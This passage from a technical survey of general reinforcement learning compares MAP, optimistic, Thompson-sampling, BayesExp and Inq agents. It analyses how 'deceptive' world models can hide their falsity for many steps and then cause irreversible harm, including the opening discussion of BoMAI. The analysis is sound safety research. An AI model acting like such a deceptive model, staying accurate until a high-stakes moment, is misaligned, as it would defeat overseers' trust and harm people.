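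A deceptive model could therefore predict accurately for a million low-stakes steps and make its first false prediction when an error would do serious harm. Under the theorem, that is only one error, and lowering the model's weight afterwards doesn't undo the damage. Participants in the 2019 discussion of BoMAI raised this problem with its asymptotic guarantee. One noted that the guarantee allows simulated aliens to cause trouble any finite number of times, and another that a single bad episode could be a disaster. Christiano said that this kind of safety is easier to prove than it sounds if one assumes that nothing goes irreversibly wrong in the meantime.

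The totals also leave out every action the agent doesn't take. For the actions it does take, they include all possible outcomes, even those that never occurred. In World 1, the greedy MAP agent always takes A and has a squared error of exactly zero, but it still loses 0.4 of expected reward at every step.

The MAP model can even stay false forever while its tested predictions become perfect. Poland and Hutter give an example in which the environment always outputs 0 and the true model has a prior weight of 1/8. A false model with weight 7/8 predicts a 1 with probability 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third, and so on. Its predictions approach the truth so quickly that it always has more posterior weight than the true model, and it ends up with about 67% of the total. If that model also predicted too low a reward for an action the agent never tries, more data on the agent's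 usual actions would never displace it.

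## Optimistic agents, which act on the most promising surviving model

A false under-report with enough prior weight can stop a MAP agent or a mixture agent from trying an action. An optimistic agent ignores prior weights and plans with whichever model predicts the most reward among those that experience has not ruled out.

This approach, called optimism in the face of uncertainty, is most familiar from bandit problems. An upper-confidence-bound rule adds a bonus to each action's average reward so far, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. An action can therefore have a high total merely because the agent has rarely tried it, but with further trials the total moves towards the action's true average reward.

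Upper confidence bounds need repeated trials in the same situation. In a general environment, the result of an action may depend on the entire history, and no history occurs twice. Cohen and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the method beyond Markov environments with finitely many states. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, avoid the problem with an agent that is optimistic about whole world models instead of single actions.

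### Following the best prediction until it fails

Suppose the class is finite and contains the truth, and every model in it is deterministic. The agent then works as follows:

1. Among the models that agree with the history so far, find the model and policy with the highest predicted value.
2. Follow that policy, and after each step delete every model that predicted a different observation or reward.
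3. When the model in use is deleted, go back to step 1.

The agent has no reason to switch earlier. If another surviving model later predicted a better continuation, the two models would still have agreed about all the rewards up to that point. The old policy followed by the better continuation would then have had a higher predicted value from the start, and the agent would have chosen it. (This argument needs geometric discounting, meaning a constant discount factor γ.)

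If the class of models is finite, the agent can delete only finitely many of them. After the last deletion, it receives exactly the rewards its current model predicts. The agent chose that model as the most promising candidate, and the true model was also a candidate, so these rewards are at least as much as the best policy could earn. The agent therefore acts optimally from then on, even if its model is wrong about actions it doesn't take.

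The same reasoning limits the number of clearly suboptimal steps, meaning steps at which the agent's future discounted reward falls short of the best still attainable by more than ε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a value can be at most 1/(1 − γ). Rewards more than about ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ) steps ahead add up to no more than ε. If the model in use stays correct for that long, the shortfall can't exceed ε. Clearly suboptimal steps therefore occur only within that many steps before the model in use fails. Each failure removes at least one false model, so for a class of |M| models the total is at most

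(|M| − 1) × ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 (1% of the maximum value), each false model can account for about 460 such steps, so a thousand can account for about 460,000.

This bound grows with the number of models, not its logarithm, so it looks much worse than the mixture's bound on prediction errors. But it covers losses that the prediction bounds leave out, such as the greedy agent's loss in World 1 of the two-armed example, because it compares the optimist's policy with the best available policy, even if the optimist has never tried it.

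For some classes of models, no agent can avoid taking more suboptimal steps as the class grows. If a reward is behind one of 1,000 doors, and each of 1,000 models names a different door, opening an empty door rules out only one model. An unlucky agent therefore opens 999 empty doors. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) uses a noisy version, in which one of N actions is slightly better than the rest, to show that the number of suboptimal steps must grow in proportion to N for some classes.

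Many classes are easier because a single observation can discredit many models at once. In *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) build models out of laws, each of which predicts some features of the next observation. In their example, the observation is a fixed list of binary features, and each law gives the value of one feature. Twenty features allow more than a million models but only 40 laws. An observation that contradicts a law rules out every model that uses it. Since 20 of the laws are true, the agent can run into at most 20 contradictions.

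### Deleting models when outcomes are random

When outcomes are random, a false model may never assign probability zero to what happens. Sunehag and Hutter's stochastic agent therefore deletes a model when the probability the model assigns to the history falls below a fraction z of the highest probability any model assigns. The agent also looks for the most optimistic surviving model at every step, because a model can stop being the most optimistic without being deleted.

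Bad luck may lead the agent to delete the true model. Each false model has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability it gives to the history divided by the probability the true model gives. If the data come from the true model, the expected value of this ratio never exceeds 1. By Doob's martingale inequality, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 1/z is therefore at most z. Adding these bounds over the |M| − 1 false models shows that the agent ever deletes the true model with probability at most z(|M| − 1).

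If the true model survives, every false model either loses so much likelihood that the agent deletes it, or comes to predict the results of the agent's own policy accurately. Sunehag and Hutter conclude that, with probability at least 1 − z(|M| − 1), the agent's value eventually stays within any chosen ε of the best attainable. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. Their 2015 paper bounds the number of steps with a shortfall above ε for an agent that maximizes only the next reward and uses a different deletion test. Up to logarithmic factors, this bound grows as |M|/ε². They conjecture, but do not prove, a similar result for agents that plan further ahead.

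### The two worlds without the prior

In both worlds of the running example, the class has two models. With z = 0.01, the agent has at most a 1% chance of deleting the true one. Each trial of B changes the likelihood ratio by a factor of 9, so the agent deletes a model when the outcomes against it outnumber those in its favour by three (9² = 81 is not enough, but 9³ = 729 is).

In World 1, the true model gives B an expected reward of 0.9, while the deceptive model predicts that no action has an expected reward above A's 0.5. The agent therefore takes B at the first step. It deletes the deceptive model after about 3.7 trials on average and loses no reward by testing B. In about one run in 730, unlucky outcomes lead it to delete the true model instead. It then takes A forever and never rules out the deceptive model, because both models make the same predictions about A.

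In World 2, the deceptive model predicts 0.9 for B, so the agent again starts with B. It usually deletes the deceptive model and moves to A after the same average of 3.7 trials, which reduce its expected reward by about 1.5. If each trial also carries the 10% chance of irreversible harm from the earlier example, the chance of harm before the agent gives up B is about 32%.

The prior odds do not affect these calculations, so odds of a million to 1 would give the same results as 1,000 to 1. The amount of evidence the agent requires depends on z, which must be smaller for a larger class. With 1,000 false models and a 1% risk of deleting the truth, z is 0.00001 and the required lead in World 2 is six, which takes 7.5 trials on average. With 2^100 false models, the lead is 34, which takes about 43 trials. The evidence needed against one model therefore grows slowly with the size of the class,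 and the total number of trials becomes large because the agent may have to test many models in turn.

### Why under-reports lose their power

An optimistic agent values each policy at the highest prediction among the surviving models. While the true model survives, an under-reporting model can't pull the best policy's value below what the true model predicts. The agent's top predicted value is therefore at least as high as the best value it can actually attain.

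Optimism prevents the paralysis that a dogmatic prior causes in AIXI. Suppose an optimistic agent's model class contains the true environment and one that predicts hell, meaning zero reward forever, after any departure from a policy π. If departing is better, the true model predicts more reward for departing than for staying. The agent therefore departs, unless another model predicts even more reward, and the first reward above zero rules out the hell model. If π is the best policy, the agent may never test the hell model's prediction, but it loses no reward as a result.

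An optimistic agent acts on the highest reward prediction in its model class, and then either the reward arrives or the model that predicted it loses likelihood. Sunehag and Hutter write that optimistic agents check whether a policy is as good as their models allow but "not whether something is bad or very bad".

False predictions about poor actions can therefore last forever. Suppose World 1 has a third action, C, which gives a reward with probability 0.3, and the class also contains models that predict 0, 0.2 or 0.6 for it. The agent earns 0.9 from B and never tries C, so it never tests these predictions. It loses no reward, but anyone who consulted its surviving models about C would get unreliable answers. If B became unavailable, the agent would try C, because the model that predicts 0.6 ranks C above A.

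MERL, the algorithm that Lattimore and colleagues propose, tests low predictions too. It looks for the policy for which the surviving models' predicted values differ most. If the difference is large enough, MERL follows that policy for a while and compares the reward with the highest and lowest predictions. At least one of those predictions must be substantially wrong, and repeated tests eventually eliminate a false model. Sunehag and Hutter call this irrational, since MERL may investigate an option worth at most 0.3 when another is sure to give 0.9. Their objection is convincing if only reward matters, but someone who also wants the surviving models to be accurate about untried actions would have a reason to accept the reward lost to MERL's tests.

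An optimistic agent can also skip a test whose information is worth more than the reward lost by running it. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) describes two models that disagree about which of two actions is slightly more likely to give a reward. A third action gives almost no reward, but one model predicts either 0 or a tiny reward, with equal probability, and the other always predicts half that tiny reward. Trying the third action once would identify the true model. The optimistic algorithm in the comparison never tries it, because neither model ranks it first. For a run of 10,000 steps, the other two actions differ by only about 0.00125 in their probability of reward, too little to detect reliably in that time.

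### Using a false over-report to force a test

Sunehag and Hutter defend optimism by weakening the usual axioms of rational choice. The standard axioms lead to an agent with a single set of probabilities. Their version allows several sets, and the agent accepts a bet that looks favourable under any of them. They argue that this makes sense for an agent that faces a long series of choices and sees the outcome of a bet only if it accepts.

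An example with six positions in a row illustrates the benefit. The agent starts at position 1, where the reward is 0, and positions 2 to 5 each give −1. One model predicts +1 at position 6 and the other predicts −1. With equal weights on the two models and γ = 0.9, a mixture agent values the journey to position 6 at about −1.5, even allowing for the option to turn back, so it stays where it is. An optimistic agent acts on the first model and makes the journey, which is worth about +3.1 if position 6 does give +1.

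A mixture agent would also go to position 6 if its class contained a third model that predicted a very high reward there. The prediction is too high, but it leads the agent to collect the evidence that refutes it, and the agent then learns which of the other two models is right.

Sunehag and Hutter apply the same idea to AIXI by giving it several priors and letting it act on the one that predicts the highest value. They prove that its value approaches the best attainable under two conditions. Every prior must give the true environment positive weight, and from some time on, at least one prior must always estimate the best attainable value at or above its true level. A dogmatic prior in the set therefore doesn't prevent this convergence if another prior is optimistic enough. They suggest using several natural-looking universal machines, which they say reduces but doesn't fully solve the problem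 of choosing one.

### What false high predictions can cost

An optimistic agent's only defence against an absurd model is to test it by acting on it. A tiny prior weight limits a model's influence on a Bayesian agent, but an optimistic agent follows whichever model in its class predicts the most reward, however small that model's prior weight. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a child wonders whether he can fly. If he had been an optimistic agent with even one model in which flying worked, he would have jumped.

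An optimistic agent can also take a long time to refute a false model that predicts a delayed reward. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and the best real policy earns 0.5 per step, for a value of 50. A false model predicts no reward for 68 steps and then 1 per step forever. Its predicted value is 100 × 0.99^68, or about 50.5, so the agent follows it and goes 68 steps without reward before the prediction fails. Testing a thousand such models, each with a different best policy, could take the agent nearly 70,000 steps.

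An optimistic agent can lose more than time, because the model it follows may lead it into a trap. Suppose the true model predicts that action D ends all reward forever, while a false one predicts that D yields a reward of 1 forever. The agent takes D immediately. It ignores the true model's prediction for the same reason that it ignores false threats, which is that another model predicts more reward. One observation then refutes the false model, but the agent can no longer earn any reward by using what it has learned.

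The error bound hardly reflects this disaster because it compares the agent with the best policy still available. Inside the trap every policy is worth zero, so the agent counts as optimal from then on. Lattimore and colleagues note that in some unrealistic classes an algorithm that minimised the number of suboptimal steps would head straight for a trap. They attribute this to a flaw in the criterion, since such behaviour is clearly not good. Sunehag and Hutter consider their bounds directly meaningful if the agent can always recover. For other cases, they mention ruling out potentially disastrous actions before applying optimism.

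### Classes in which some model always predicts more

The finite bounds do not apply when the class contains every computable environment. After any history, and for any next action, this class includes a model that fits all the data and predicts the maximum reward forever. Every action therefore looks equally promising to an optimistic agent, and ruling out a model whose prediction fails leaves infinitely many others that predict the maximum reward. Lattimore and colleagues state that no algorithm has a single finite bound on its suboptimal steps that holds for every environment in this class.

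The agent can handle some infinite classes of models because a finite set of models comes close to every member. For instance, if B's chance of paying could be any number from 0 to 1, each possible chance would be within 0.01 of one of 50 evenly spaced values. The agent can run the finite algorithm on these representatives and accept a small error, though their number may still be enormous.

For countable classes, Sunehag and Hutter's agent starts with a few models and adds the rest one at a time from an ordered list. It adds the next model only when its current models have disagreed about the chosen action on fewer steps than a budget that grows with time. For deterministic environments and an agent that cares only about the next reward, they prove that the fraction of suboptimal steps tends to zero if the budget grows slowly enough. They have no such result for random environments, where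 they cannot bound how long disagreement will last after a model is added.

This method brings back part of the problem with priors. Until the agent adds the true model, the models in use may all undervalue the best action. In World 1, if the deceptive model comes first on the list, the agent takes A until it adds a model that ranks B higher. A budget that adds models faster shortens the wait but allows more errors later. The agent can't stop adding models once it has the true one, because it doesn't know which one is true.

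### Faster learning in structured classes

Since 2022, a series of papers has applied the same method to model classes with more structure. *Optimistic MLE* (Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2022) keeps every model whose log-likelihood is within β of the best, which corresponds to a threshold of z = e^(−β). In each round, the algorithm finds the most optimistic surviving model and that model's best policy. It then collects data with this policy or with variants that add exploratory actions. The paper assumes that the true model is in the class, that the environment restarts after each episode and that the reward is a known function of the observation. Because of this last assumption, a model can get rewards wrong only by predicting the wrong observations.

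For the problems they study, the total shortfall of the optimistic policies over K episodes grows roughly as √K, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks as 1/√K. This result also requires that the class of models limit how often deceptive models can surprise the agent. When the model chosen in each round fits the data from all earlier rounds, its errors about the new policies must add up to little over the rounds. The class of 1,000 doors meets this condition only with a complexity term that grows with the number of doors. The theorem therefore implies fast learning when the agent can learn a lot about some actions by trying others, as in a Markov decision process with few states.

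*Reinforcement learning for quantum processes with memory* (2026) extends the method to quantum systems, and *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) extends it to games with hidden information, using likelihood-based sets of models. The games paper allows a smaller chance of error in each successive period, so that the true model provably stays in every set with probability at least 1 − δ. But *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) stresses that optimism works well only when uncertainty shrinks quickly, and that it is not the best rule for every class of models.

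Finding the most optimistic model is also hard. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022), which introduced the likelihood method, notes that a naive search can take exponential time. *Minimax Optimal Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Multinomial Logistic MDPs* (2026) describes a similar search as computationally challenging, and its simulations use a local maximum instead. An approximate search weakens the protection against under-reports, because if it misses the true model's high prediction for an action, the agent may not try that action even though the true model has survived.

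## Thompson sampling, which acts on a model drawn at random from the posterior

In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one model at random, with each model's probability equal to its posterior weight. The agent follows the best policy for that model for a period, updates the posterior on what it has observed, and draws again. The method falls between optimism, in which the agent acts on its most promising model however improbable that model is, and the MAP approach, in which it acts only on the most probable one. William Thompson proposed the method for bandit problems in 1933.

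The random draw is the agent's only source of exploration. The agent plans as though the model it drew were true, so it has no reason to give up reward for information. *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization* (2020) describes an agent that repeatedly looks for gold in a branching tree and can use a sensor to locate it, at a small loss of reward. The Bayes-optimal agent uses the sensor in the first episode and goes straight to the gold from then on. A Thompson agent never uses it, because every model it might draw already specifies where the gold is.

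### How long to follow each model

In a bandit problem, the agent can draw a new model at every step because each action gives its result immediately. In other problems, a reward may come only after a long series of actions that earn nothing. Suppose a model with a tenth of the posterior weight predicts a large reward after 20 such steps, and turning back is optimal under every other model. An agent that redraws at every step completes all 20 steps with probability 0.1^20 per attempt, while one that keeps each model for 20 steps completes them with probability 0.1.

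The agent in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) therefore keeps each model for one effective horizon, the number of steps after which all later rewards together carry less than a fraction ε of the total discounted weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this is 459 steps. The agent lowers ε towards zero over time, so it keeps each model for slowly increasing periods.

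An example in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows why exploring for less than the effective horizon may not be enough. A path as long as that horizon is closed at first but may open at any time, and the agent can't tell whether it is open without walking to the end. An agent that stops walking the whole path will miss a later opening and fall short of the best attainable value by a fixed amount.

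Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, warn that an agent may never learn the best policy if it redraws its model too often, and that it is slow to use new data if it keeps each model too long. They suggest keeping each model for about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The agent in *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022) keeps each model for this long on average by redrawing at each step with probability 1 − γ.

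Leike and colleagues' agent finishes each stretch even if the first observation refutes the model it drew, so it can act on a refuted model for another 458 steps. Stopping early could prevent this, but it complicates the theory. Osband and Van Roy found an error in an earlier proof for an agent that redrew at times that depended on its observations, although they think the result itself may be true.

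### What converges, and why

Leike and colleagues assume a countable class of models that contains the true environment, and a prior that gives every model positive weight. They prove that the expected gap between the best value still attainable and the value of the agent's policy tends to zero. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and they think a concrete one is probably impossible for such broad classes. The result also depends on the true environment being in the class. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) shows that in a bandit with two models, both wrong, the posterior may settle on one of them or never settle.

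The proof relies on the true model keeping some weight, w. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) shows for bandits that the expected value of 1/w after the next observation equals its current value, whichever action the agent takes. A positive quantity with this property converges to a finite limit with probability 1, so w can't shrink to zero, and the agent never stops drawing the true model.

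If all the models are deterministic, only those that recommend nearly optimal policies keep their weight in the end. When the agent draws a model that predicts more than the best attainable value, it follows that model's policy and gets less reward than predicted. An under-reporting model may keep its weight when it is drawn, as in World 1 of the two-armed example, where it recommends A and predicts A's rewards correctly. But when the agent draws the true model and follows the best policy, it gets more reward than the under-reporting model predicted.

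When outcomes are random, a false model can gain weight by luck, so Leike and colleagues use a different argument. The posterior eventually almost stops changing, and the models that still have weight must then predict nearly the same results for the agent's behaviour. That behaviour includes following each of these models' optimal policies from time to time. Each model's value estimates must therefore be nearly right for both the best policy and the policy that is optimal under that model. The model's estimate for the second policy is at least as high as for the first, so the second policy is nearly as good as the best.

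Thompson sampling is enough to overcome a dogmatic prior. If a false model, in which leaving the prescribed policy leads to zero reward forever, has 100 times the weight of the true environment, the agent draws the true environment in about one of every 101 stretches after ruling out the other models. If leaving the policy is better in that environment, the agent then leaves, and the first reward above zero rules out the false model. This may take much longer if the model class includes the Bayes mixture itself, because the mixture can then have nearly all the weight, and the agent would behave like AIXI in nearly every stretch.

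The theorem doesn't imply that the agent learns the truth about every action. Leike and colleagues point out that the posterior generally concentrates on models the agent can't distinguish from the true one. If none of the models that keep their posterior weight recommends an action, the agent may stop trying it, and false predictions about it can go uncorrected.

### Detours that never stop

Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, which would require the gap between its value and the optimal value to vanish with probability 1. In Leike and colleagues' counterexample, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, and a two-step detour gives none. For every k there is a model in which the detour leads to something better from step k onwards, but in the true environment it never does.

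At any time, infinitely many of these models are still untested, so the agent keeps drawing one and making the detour. After the first step of a detour, it would do best to turn back, but it follows the drawn model and takes the second step. At that moment its value is at least (γ − γ²)/2 below the best attainable, or 0.045 for γ = 0.9. This shortfall recurs forever, although the probability of it occurring at a given time tends to zero.

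Leike and colleagues leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that the gap vanishes on average over time. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, credit them with proving that it is, but the 2016 theorem covers only the expected gap. Cohen and colleagues also construct a different randomised agent, Inq, that is strongly asymptotically optimal.

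### Mistakes the agent can recover from

Regret is the total undiscounted reward the agent loses compared with following the best policy from the first step. Unlike asymptotic optimality, it includes losses from opportunities the agent has already destroyed.

Some environments make large regret unavoidable. Osband and Van Roy describe one in which the agent first chooses between two actions, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. If each action is equally likely to be the good one, every agent loses half the possible reward on average.

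Leike and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the environment is recoverable. This means that if an agent follows the worst possible policy for t steps and then switches to the best one, the value available after the switch approaches, as t grows, what it would have been had the agent followed the best policy all along. Under this assumption and mild conditions on discounting, Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step tends to zero.

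With a constant discount factor, the recoverability assumption is very demanding. The agent's horizon stays the same length, so recovery has to become faster as time passes. Leike and colleagues suggest a discount function that makes the horizon grow slowly, giving the agent more time to recover. Even then, their theorem does not guarantee that the agent will avoid traps.

### The two worlds again

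In the two-armed example, the agent can draw a new model at every step, so each period lasts one step. The deceptive model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in its favour.

In World 1 the agent takes A whenever it draws the deceptive model, and learns nothing from it. It takes 1,001 periods on average to draw the true model and try B. B gives a reward nine times in ten, and each reward divides the odds in favor of the deceptive model by 9, so the average wait for the next draw of the true model falls to about 112 periods, then 13, then 2. After four rewards in a row, which take about 1,130 periods in all, the deceptive model is no longer the most probable. By then the agent has lost roughly 450 in expected reward, at 0.4 per period. The greedy agent loses 0.4 per period forever, while an optimistic agent tries B in the first period.

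That figure does not account for setbacks. If B fails on the first trial, the odds rise to 9,000 to 1 and the next wait to about 9,000 periods. Half of all runs still displace the deceptive model within about 1,100 periods, but the average over all runs is infinite. Each additional failure in excess of B's successes is about nine times less likely but makes the wait about nine times longer, so each adds about the same amount to the average, and the total grows without limit. Liu and Li's result about 1/w also shows how rare runs dominate the average, because 1/w is the average wait for the next draw of the true model. Averaged over all runs, that wait stays at 1,001 periods after any number of trials, although in most runs it soon falls to almost 1.

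Liu and Li study the same kind of problem, in which two models agree that one action gives a reward half the time and disagree about the other action. They show that if the true model has a small prior weight p, the worst-case regret over T steps grows in proportion to √(T/p). A prior weight of 1/1,001 therefore makes the worst-case regret about 22 times as large as a weight of 1/2 does. They conclude that Thompson sampling can explore too little.

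This doesn't contradict the much better guarantees for average regret, because those average over worlds drawn from the agent's own prior. World 1 has a prior probability of 1/1,001, so a loss of 450 there adds only about 0.45 to the average. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, for Markov decision processes with finitely many states and episodes of fixed length, Thompson sampling's average regret grows at essentially the best possible worst-case rate under any prior. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that such bounds allow poor performance in individual worlds, and that some later algorithms add optimism to get guarantees for the worst case.

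In World 2 the agent draws the over-reporting model almost every time at first. That model stops being the most probable after about six periods, in which the agent tries B five times on average, as the greedy agent does. The greedy agent then never tries B again, but the Thompson agent still draws the over-reporting model occasionally, so it keeps testing B and the model's weight eventually falls towards zero.

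The extra trials of B reduce reward only slightly but raise the risk of harm substantially. The agent tries B about a dozen times in the first million periods. If each trial carries a 10% chance of irreversible harm, the total chance of harm over those periods is about 70%, compared with 40% for the greedy agent. Since the trials never stop, harm eventually becomes almost certain.

### Control in proportion to weight

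A Thompson agent follows a deceptive model in a share of stretches equal to that model's posterior weight. If deceptive models have 2% of the weight, the agent draws one about once in 50 stretches and has an 87% chance of drawing at least one in 100 stretches. For that stretch, the agent plans entirely by the deceptive model, even if every other model predicts that the plan will be disastrous.

In an agent that averages over its models, a 2% posterior weight on deceptive models can change only close decisions. A MAP agent acts on the single most probable model, so that weight has no effect unless a deceptive model ranks first. Under Thompson sampling, a deceptive model will very likely control the agent occasionally, but each time only until the next draw.

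An agent that acts on the mixture also benefits from agreement among models. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit with one safe arm that gives a reward slightly below 1 and n other arms, exactly one of which gives 1 while the rest give 0. Under each of n models, a different one of these n arms gives 1. Suppose n is 1,000, the safe arm gives 0.995 and γ is 0.99. The Bayes-optimal agent takes the safe arm because every model predicts that it is nearly the best. The Thompson agent never takes the safe arm, since it isn't the best under any single model, and tries about 500 arms on average before it finds the one that gives 1.

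Suppose the deceptive models hold 2% of the weight and predict accurately except at one rare moment, when they predict a reward of 1 for a ruinous action. The other models predict 0 for that action and 0.5 for a safe one. A mixture agent that compares these rewards values the ruinous action at 0.02 and avoids it, while a Thompson agent takes it with probability 2%.

If the agent draws another model at that moment, it avoids the harm but leaves the false prediction untested, so the deceptive models keep their 2% weight and the risk is the same at the next similar moment. Over 50 such moments, the chance of at least one ruinous choice is about 64%. If the ruinous action is always available, the agent will take it after about 50 stretches on average. Even a model with a weight of one in a million would be drawn after about a million stretches if it kept that weight. This is one reason some designs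 combine posterior sampling with an advisor.

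## Knowledge-seeking agents, BayesExp and Inq

Unlike a Thompson sampling agent, a knowledge-seeking agent chooses actions for what they will teach it, whether or not any likely model recommends them. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes an agent that acts only to learn, not to earn reward. Two later agents, BayesExp and Inq, divide their time between learning and earning reward.

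### How much an agent expects to learn

An agent learns from an outcome to the extent that its posterior weights move. The usual measure of such a move is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same possibilities, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = the sum, over all possibilities x, of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

This is the average amount by which P's log-probability for what happens exceeds Q's, if P is correct. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

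The information gain from an outcome is KL(new posterior ‖ current posterior). The agent doesn't know the outcome in advance, so it calculates the expected information gain by averaging over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities under its Bayes mixture. Cohen and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent can predict that its beliefs will move but not in which direction, because if it could predict the direction, it would already have moved them.

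In World 1 of the two-armed example, the mixture gives B a probability of about 0.10 of paying. If B pays, the odds in favour of the deceptive model fall from 1,000 to about 111, an information gain of 0.0116 nats. If B fails, the odds rise to 9,000, a gain of 0.0006 nats. This counts as a gain because the posterior has moved, even though the agent has become more confident of something false. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the average gain is about 0.00175 nats.

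The same quantity can be written as the posterior-weighted average of KL(ν ‖ ξ) over all models ν, a form that *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) attributes to Lattimore. Here ν and ξ stand for the model's and the mixture's predictions. The agent can therefore learn from an action only if its models assign different probabilities to the outcomes. If every model gives heads a probability of 0.5 on a coin flip, the mixture does too, every term is zero, and the agent has no reason to watch the coin.

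An earlier kind of knowledge-seeking agent maximised the entropy of its observations, so it looked for outcomes it could not predict. In deterministic environments, this amounts to finding out which model is true, because nothing else is uncertain. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that in random environments, noise distracts the agent from telling its models apart. In the MIRI interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau says that his earlier agent might stare at a detuned television forever.

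In World 1, the outcome of A has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while the outcome of B has an entropy of only 0.33 nats by the agent's own predictions. An entropy-seeking agent would therefore take A forever and never test the deceptive model. An information-seeking agent would take B at every step, because it can't learn anything from A.

According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the main advantage of the information-seeking agent is that it does not seek reward, so it can explore all the time, and its predictions become accurate even for actions it does not take. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents software for running small versions of these agents, adds that knowledge is a less arbitrary goal than reward because it depends only on the model class and the prior. Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids actions leading to inescapable traps, though presumably only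 if its models predict the trap.

A purely knowledge-seeking agent is of little use to anyone who wants reward. In World 2 it also takes B at every step and soon refutes the over-reporting model, but it then keeps taking B and loses 0.4 in expected reward per step forever.

### BayesExp: learning in bursts

Two different algorithms are called BayesExp. The one in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* comes from Lattimore's 2013 thesis and uses a threshold ε that falls towards zero over time. At each step, the agent works out the most it could expect to learn over its next effective horizon. If that exceeds ε, the agent follows the most informative policy for the entire horizon. Otherwise it takes one step of the Bayes-optimal policy for reward.

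The bursts become rarer because the agent has a limited amount to learn. Its expected information gains over a lifetime can't add up to more than the entropy of its prior, which measures its initial uncertainty about which model is true. In World 1 this limit is just 0.0079 nats, since the agent starts out almost certain. Each burst has an expected gain above the current threshold, ε, so only a limited number of bursts can happen at any given threshold. Outside a burst, no course of action has an expected gain above ε, and the agent's predictions for all of them are roughly accurate.

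By Lattimore's theorem, this version of BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if the effective horizon does not shrink over time and the horizon divided by ε grows more slowly than time. The second condition keeps the share of time the agent spends in bursts close to zero, because the number of bursts grows roughly as 1/ε and each lasts one horizon.

The theorem allows many choices of threshold, and the choice determines how long a deceptive model goes unrefuted. Suppose ε is 1/√t at step t and the discount factor is 0.99. In World 1 the agent ignores B until ε falls below 0.0079, which takes about 16,000 steps, and it loses about 6,400 in expected reward over that time. It then takes B 482 times in a row, far more than it needs to refute the deceptive model. If the initial odds were a million to 1, the first run of B would come after about 4.6 billion steps.

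Bursts are dangerous in World 2. With the same threshold, the first burst can't begin before step 4, and the agent then tries B on every step for at least 69 steps. If each trial of B carries a 10% chance of irreversible harm, the chance of harm during that burst exceeds 99.9%. About ten trials would nearly always settle the question, but the agent commits to exploring for a full horizon.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) describes the second BayesExp. The agent's model class has a finite number K of models, which start with equal weights, and its threshold is fixed. The agent considers only policies that are optimal for some surviving model or for the mixture. Among these, it finds the policy with the largest distance between some surviving model's predictions and the mixture's over the next d steps, where d is the effective horizon. If that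 distance is above the threshold, the agent follows the policy for d steps. It keeps a running total of each model's squared distance from the mixture and deletes a model when its total passes a limit.

This design has a finite bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps at which the agent's value is more than ε below the best attainable is at most

416 × K × d × ln(4K/δ²) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

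For two models, γ = 0.99, a shortfall of 1% of the maximum value and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 47 billion steps. Lattimore and Hutter concede that the constant is large, but the algorithm doesn't use it. They prove that the algorithm learns much faster in bandits whose arms differ clearly. They also construct classes for which no algorithm could improve on the worst case by more than constants and a logarithmic factor.

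### Inq: expeditions of every length

Weak asymptotic optimality, unlike the strong version, allows an agent to perform badly infinitely often, as long as the bad periods take up a vanishing share of its time. Lattimore and Hutter, in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined both versions and proved that no deterministic agent achieves the strong one in all computable environments. The proof doesn't cover randomised agents, which can explore infinitely often even as their probability of exploring falls to zero, for example by exploring with probability 1/t at step t.

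Choosing random actions at that rate is not enough in general environments, because an agent has to explore when there is something to learn. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, observes that such an agent may miss something that appears only at increasingly rare moments. If an opportunity exists only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16, ..., the agent makes on average only one exploratory move at those steps over its whole life, and in about 29% of runs it makes none.

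Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, does this. Cohen and colleagues build it from expeditions. An m-step expedition is a plan that specifies an action for each of the next m steps, depending on what the agent has seen since the plan began. For every length m, Inq finds the m-step expedition with the highest expected information gain. It does this at every step, so besides the expedition that starts now there are others of the same length that started 1, 2, and up to m − 1 steps ago. At each step, the probability of taking the action that one of these expeditions recommends is

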